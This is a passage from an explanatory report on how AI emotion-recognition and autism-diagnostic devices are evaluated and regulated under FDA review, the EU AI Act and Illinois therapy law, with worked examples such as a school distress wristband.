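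Withholding an answer is a sensible precaution here, because the doctor can refer the child to a specialist. The company and the FDA had also agreed that more than 65% of positive results and more than 85% of negative results should be right. The 85% target was demanding because calling every child non-autistic would have been right 71% of the time.

Since then, a clearance letter from the FDA (2025) has allowed Cognoa to retrain the algorithm and adjust its cut-offs under a plan agreed in advance, without a new application for each change. Cognoa did no new clinical testing for that clearance, but it must check each update. Changing the cut-offs can raise the share of children who get an answer. *Digital Mental Health*, a review of authorised products (Albitar, Ulisse and colleagues, 2026), gives a later figure of 63.0% for that share.

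EarliPoint, from EarliTec Diagnostics, tracks a child's gaze while the child watches videos of social scenes. The software converts the gaze pattern into a score that usually falls between −30 and +30. A score of 0 or below counts as consistent with autism, a score above 3 as not consistent, and anything between as borderline. Innolitics' *EarliPoint Assessment* (2026), a copy of the FDA's documents, gives a sensitivity of 80.2% and a specificity of 81.3% for children aged 16 months to 7 years.

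Those figures come from 676 of the 1,064 children in two studies. EarliTec left out 136 with borderline scores and 252 whose specialists were unsure of their own diagnosis. If borderline scores counted as negative, sensitivity would fall to 69.0%. Excluding borderline scores is reasonable if doctors investigate those children further. Excluding the uncertain diagnoses is harder to defend if the figures are meant to guide practice, because doctors may most want help with those children, although the researchers had no clear diagnosis to score the software against.

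Both products must carry a statement that they are not stand-alone diagnostic tests. The FDA also requires devices of this type to report sensitivity, specificity and the proportions of positive and negative results that are correct, to explain how the cut-offs were chosen, and to show that the intended users can operate them correctly. A company that sells an emotion detector as a wellness product does not have to publish any of this.

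Authorisation does not establish that a device improves patients' health. *Digital Health Technologies Diagnostic Applications*, a policy from the insurer BlueCross BlueShield of South Carolina, concludes that the evidence for Canvas Dx is insufficient to determine whether it does. Accurate results could still shorten the wait for a diagnosis, which can reach 18 months after a first screening. To persuade the insurer, Cognoa could randomly assign clinics to use the device or not, then compare how soon autistic children get a correct diagnosis and begin support.

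### Does any authorised device claim to detect emotion?

Albitar and colleagues searched FDA records up to 14 May 2026 and found 16 prescription or clinician-directed products for mental health treatment or diagnosis. None is described as detecting emotion. Most deliver therapy exercises, test attention or help diagnose autism.

NightWare comes closest to emotion recognition. It uses heart rate and movement data from a smartwatch to detect likely nightmares in people with post-traumatic stress disorder, then vibrates to interrupt them. Its task is narrower than general emotion detection because the wearer is asleep, which rules out climbing stairs, drinking coffee and most conversation as explanations for a racing heart. Another product, Freespira, treats panic disorder and post-traumatic stress by measuring people's breathing and training them to change it, so it does not need to identify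 their feelings.

The search left out over-the-counter products and some other device categories, so it could have missed an authorised emotion detector. The examples that FDA staff showed at a November 2025 meeting did not include one either. The agency also said at the meeting that it had authorised more than 1,200 devices with AI and that none of them used generative AI for mental health.

### Europe's ban at work and in education

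Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The reasons given in the Act's preamble include the limited reliability of such systems and the imbalance of power between employers and workers or schools and pupils, which would remain even if better software made the systems reliable.

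Outside those settings, emotion recognition is generally legal but classed as "high-risk", so providers must manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight and meet accuracy standards. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026) also class medical and safety uses in schools and workplaces as high-risk. They state that a high-risk system can still be unlawful under other rules, such as data protection law.

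These rules depend on what counts as biometric data, which the Commission defines broadly. Its definition covers faces, voices, gait, typing rhythm, heartbeats and brain activity, even when the system is not used to identify anyone. It excludes the content of typed text. heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms* notes that a smartwatch that detects feelings from heart rate would be high-risk under the draft.

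Two versions of the same product can fall on different sides of the boundary. If Ufonia used its phone agent in the EU, inferring frustration from a patient's tone of voice would use biometric data, while inferring it from the transcript alone probably would not, by the Commission's reasoning on text. Both versions would expose the patient equally to a wrong guess.

The draft treats software that infers disease from a patient's gait as high-risk because it uses biometric data to sort people by health. A voice test for depression seems to do the same, so a developer probably could not avoid the high-risk category by describing the software as detecting depression rather than emotion.

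Some providers can exempt a system from high-risk status if they document why it poses little risk and register it in an EU database. Systems that profile people, which includes automatically assessing their health or behaviour, are not eligible, so few emotion recognition products could use this exemption.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and they note that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new deadline for emotion recognition systems, 16 months later than planned. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Both dates were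 proposals when those summaries appeared, but the amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Medical devices belong to that second group. Software intended for diagnosis, monitoring or treatment already needs clinical evidence under EU device law, and an independent body must usually assess it before sale. If the software also infers emotion, it can be high-risk under the AI Act both as a medical device and as an emotion recognition system. Device law still applies during the postponement.

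### A distress wristband at school

Suppose a school in Dublin wants a wristband for Tom, a 13-year-old autistic pupil who speaks little and sometimes hits his head when a classroom gets too loud. The band would message his teaching assistant whenever it inferred distress from his pulse and sweating.

Because the band infers an emotion from biometric data in a school, the ban applies unless the band is used for medical or safety reasons. Preventing Tom from injuring himself is a plausible safety reason. A device that his doctor recommends as part of his care has a good claim to be medical, but a product sold to improve pupils' wellbeing does not. In earlier guidelines on prohibited practices, the Commission interprets the exception narrowly and says it does not cover general stress monitoring.

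In the United States, a company can avoid device review by calling its band a wellness product. In a European school, that label could make the band illegal, so the company has an incentive to call it a medical product instead, though device law would then apply. The school should therefore ask the seller what the band's official intended purpose is and whether it is certified as a medical device for that purpose.

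Some designs are harder to classify. A band that showed the assistant only Tom's pulse would leave the interpretation to a person. A band that predicted head-hitting, as the hospital software predicted aggression, might not infer an emotion, but the Act's definition of emotion recognition also includes intentions. A seller who relied on that distinction would be taking a legal risk until a court ruled on it.

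Even if the exception applies, the school still has duties. Anyone who uses emotion recognition on people must tell them by the time they are first exposed to it, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date this duty began to apply. It also approves guidelines on the duty, which take effect only after formal adoption. A printed notice would be useless to Tom, but the staff could use pictures to show him what the band does and who gets the message, and watch whether he tries to take the band off.

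The purpose must also stay the same. If a teacher began using the readings to see whether Tom was bored in maths, or the school gave bands to the whole class to compare pupils' engagement, the safety reason would no longer cover that use.

Even if all these requirements are met, the band might not help him. In the classroom study of students with profound autism, about two in three alerts were false. The staff could test whether the alerts help by switching them on only in randomly chosen weeks, as staff on a hospital ward could. They might also reduce the noise first, since they already know it upsets him.

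### Illinois's ban in therapy

American states have begun to write their own rules. Covington's *FDA to Convene Advisory Committee Meeting on GenAI Mental Health Devices* (2025) connects the FDA's hearing with growing attention from states, including Illinois. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act took effect in August 2025. Under it, licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work, such as scheduling and, if the client consents, writing notes from recorded sessions. They may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

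The last prohibition applies however accurate the tool is. A therapist in Chicago who ran a voice test during a session, to get the kind of "gentle cue" that Kintsugi promised, would probably break the law even if the therapist made every decision. The rule protects clients from hidden analysis and therapists from pressure to defer to a score. It also rules out uses that many clients might want. For example, if a client with alexithymia brought a wristband to therapy to help name feelings, the therapist could not use its output as part of treatment.

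The same client could still wear the band at home, because the law regulates therapy and exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. The client could therefore read the data alone but might not be able to review it with a professional trained to question it. An exception for FDA-authorised devices, used openly and with the client's written consent, would allow that review without permitting secret monitoring.

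Nevada and Utah also passed laws on AI in mental health in 2025. Nevada restricts AI systems that offer to provide mental health care, and Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI. Both laws mainly target software that talks to people, so they matter less for sensors.

### Are the rules too slow and expensive?

Small companies say the cost of device review keeps useful products from patients. At the FDA hearing, the chief executive of CooperSoft asked for lower fees, clearer evidence requirements and wider use of the De Novo and breakthrough programmes. The obvious example of the risk to companies is Kintsugi, which closed after years of preparing for De Novo review.

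The first company to seek authorisation for a new kind of device carries an extra burden, because under the De Novo route it has to settle with the FDA how such a device should be tested and labelled. Later companies can use the 510(k) route, which requires them to show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Cognoa's De Novo authorisation in 2021 made the 510(k) route available to EarliPoint a year later. When EarliTec applied to cover older children, the review took about five months, from 1 October 2025 to 5 March 2026 (FDA, 2026). The clinical studies are a larger burden than a review of that length, because diagnosing a thousand children takes a long time whatever the FDA's procedures are.

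Critics think the FDA requires too little evidence. Michael Abrams of the campaign group Public Citizen said that the agency had cleared digital devices on limited evidence, and that a company could use the authorisation to defend itself when its product harmed someone. Zuckerman wants randomised trials and considers the 510(k) route unsuitable for AI mental health tools. Albitar and colleagues support part of this argument, warning doctors that 510(k) clearance does not necessarily require direct evidence of effectiveness and that authorisation is permission to sell a product.

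Delay harms patients if the product works, but whether emotion recognition products work is usually disputed. The stress score on a watch, the hospital wristband and the published voice tests all had weaknesses that a company would have an incentive to leave out of its advertising, and a faster review of the same evidence would not have removed those weaknesses.

Public money could reduce the cost of testing without lowering the standard. A health agency could record several hundred patients, have two clinicians interview each of them, and keep the diagnoses secret. Companies could then submit their voice-test software for scoring, with a limit on attempts to prevent them from tuning it to the answers. At the hearing, Miguel Amador of the company Complear Health called for shared testing facilities, and two speakers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wanted independent researchers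 to have direct access to companies' models. Wristbands would still need their own studies because their sensors differ.

The exempt products need some rule too, since far more people will use them. Full device review would be excessive for a breathing app, but regulators could reasonably require a company that sells a stress or mood score to publish how well the score agrees with what its users report, and for which groups of people. The Dutch student study did this for one watch by asking participants a few questions a day on a phone, and its main result is short enough to print on the watch's packaging.
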